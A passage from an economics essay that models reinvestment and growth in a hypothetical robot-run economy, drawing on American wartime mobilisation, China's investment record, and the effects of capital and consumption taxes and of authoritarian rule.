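The United States moved resources faster than the Soviet Union had, and with far less suffering. In the American national accounts, military spending rose from about 2 percent of output in 1940 to about 40 percent in 1944, while household consumption fell from about 70 percent to just under half. Yet households bought slightly more goods in 1944 than in 1941, because total output had grown by about half.

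Much of this growth came from people and machines that had been idle. Unemployment fell from about 10 percent in 1941 to just over 1 percent in 1944, many women took paid jobs, and factories ran extra shifts. A robot economy would have no unemployed workers to hire, but it could run existing plants at night, as in Binder's emergency scenario.

The American war effort was much less impressive as a programme of reinvestment. Private investment fell from about 14 percent of output in 1941 to 3 percent in 1943, as the government stopped most house building and car production. The government paid for most of the new war plants, and their construction peaked in 1942, before weapons production did, so the Americans also built factories first. By 1944, though, most of the output that households had given up was going into weapons. In a long war between robot economies, both sides could similarly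 spend so much on fighting that neither grew.

China has kept investment high for much longer, without a war. According to official figures, gross investment peaked at about 47 percent of output around 2011 and was still about 40 percent in 2024, roughly twice the American share. Household consumption was only about 35 percent of output around 2010 and just under 40 percent in 2024. The state encouraged investment by holding down the interest that banks paid to savers, lending cheaply to companies and local governments, and promoting officials whose regions grew quickly. Families also saved a lot because public pensions and health insurance were limited. Chinese households still consumed far more each decade because output grew so fast.

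This investment now brings less growth. In 2011, China invested about 47 percent of output and grew by about 9.5 percent, so each extra yuan of yearly output took about five yuan of investment. By 2024, growth was about 5 percent, and each extra yuan of output took about eight yuan of investment. The working-age population had stopped growing, and builders had put up many apartments that nobody lived in. As in the Soviet case, robots would help with the shortage of workers but not with the empty apartments.

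China's record suggests that a determined government can hold gross investment above 40 percent of output for two decades in peacetime. In a robot economy with a net return of 0.6 and wear of 0.1 a year, gross investment of 45 percent would produce growth of about 0.22 a year and a doubling time of just over three years. The Ramsey model predicts faster growth for private owners with an η of 1.5, so a state would have to save more than China does to outgrow a country of fairly patient capitalists.

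### How capital taxes slow growth

Governments could also lower reinvestment, especially if most voters had lost their wages and wanted a share of what the machines produced. Suppose that a government takes half of all returns on capital and gives the money to people who consume it. Owners who earned 60 percent a year now keep 30. With an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.02, the growth rate falls from 0.39 to

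(0.30 − 0.02) / 1.5 = 0.19

The doubling time rises from 1.8 years to 3.7. After ten years, the economy is 6.5 times its original size instead of 48 times.

The tax slows growth less if the government invests some of the revenue. At first the tax collects 0.30 for each unit of capital and lowers private growth by 0.20. If the government puts two-thirds of the revenue into new machines, total growth stays at 0.39, and if it invests all the revenue, growth rises to 0.49. A state that taxed owners heavily to build its own factories could therefore grow faster than one that didn't tax them, if it invested as wisely as they did.

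Trammell and Patel point out that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, because owners pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. If the tax takes half of whatever owners spend on themselves, they still reinvest 64 percent of their income, and growth stays at 0.39. The tax initially raises 18 percent of output, compared with 50 percent for the tax on returns, but its revenue grows much faster and overtakes that of the returns tax after about five years. Voters who needed help immediately might still prefer the tax on returns.

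A consumption tax has other weaknesses. Owners who expect a future government to lower it will postpone their spending, and those who want wealth for its own sake will pay little of it. It also leaves ownership of the machines unchanged. Trammell and Patel want to spread power as well as income, so they support taxing capital. Like a consumption tax, a tax on land and minerals would not slow growth, but it could not raise more than these resources earn, about 5 percent of income today.

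Any country that taxed capital unilaterally would risk losing it. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the old machines where they are and puts all new investment in the low-tax country. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. At 60 percent, this takes about eight months. Robots could also work almost anywhere, so a country could no longer count on its skilled workers to keep factories at home.

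Today, large countries can put pressure on a tax haven because its economy is small. In a robot economy, the haven's economy might soon be larger than those of the countries pressuring it. Military rivalry would make governments even more reluctant to tax, since a country that taxed away half of its owners' returns and spent the money on consumption would, after five years, have only 37 percent of the output of a rival that started out equal. Trammell and Patel's main hope is that AI will make it easier for governments to monitor one another and keep their promises, though they call this hope tenuous.

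Regulation would have a similar effect by lowering the return. In Binder's model, if slow permits raised the average wait for new buildings from six months to two years, a country would have to reinvest everything to keep up with a fast-building rival that reinvested 73 percent. Rivalry might therefore put as much pressure on planning and environmental rules as on consumption.

### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

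Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial race that follows. A dictator can hold down consumption, ignore objections to new mines and send scarce machine tools wherever they are most useful. Hiebert, in *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*, expects open societies to have the most difficulty managing public anxiety about robots, while authoritarian states concentrate on using new tools for control.

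The value of the power to restrict consumption depends on how much private owners would reinvest without it. Suppose a dictatorship reinvests 90 percent of output and a democracy leaves the decision to owners with an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.02. At a return of 0.6, the dictatorship grows at 0.54 and the democracy at 0.39. But if bad planning lowers the dictatorship's return by a third, about as much as productivity fell in Soviet industry between 1928 and 1933, its growth drops to 0.36, slightly below the democracy's. If the democracy's owners instead have an η of 3, they reinvest only 32 percent and the democracy grows at 0.19, well below even the badly planned dictatorship's 0.36.

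Saving also matters less in the first few years, when a shortage of machine tools and power stations limits how fast anyone can grow. Building quickly could matter more then, and China has shown that an authoritarian state can do it. But a democracy can also act fast when its people feel threatened. During the Second World War, the American government rationed food and fuel and halted car production, and voters re-elected President Roosevelt in 1944.

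The advantage might shrink if democracies became less democratic. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that modern democracy rests on an unusual set of conditions that may not last. Two of them, according to Binder, are that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and as soldiers. If robots did both jobs, he writes, any state could become like a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore the public because their revenue comes from oil. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think people could keep some political power even if nobody needed their work, though they accept that a robot army would make revolutions easier to suppress.

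Rulers who could ignore the public would not necessarily reinvest more. Those who wanted to dominate their neighbours would probably build factories as fast as they could, and their personal consumption would be too small to slow construction. Others might spend heavily on monuments, on gifts to keep powerful families loyal, or on security forces to protect them from their own generals. They might even limit industrial growth at home, because whoever controlled the fastest-growing factories could eventually build their own army.
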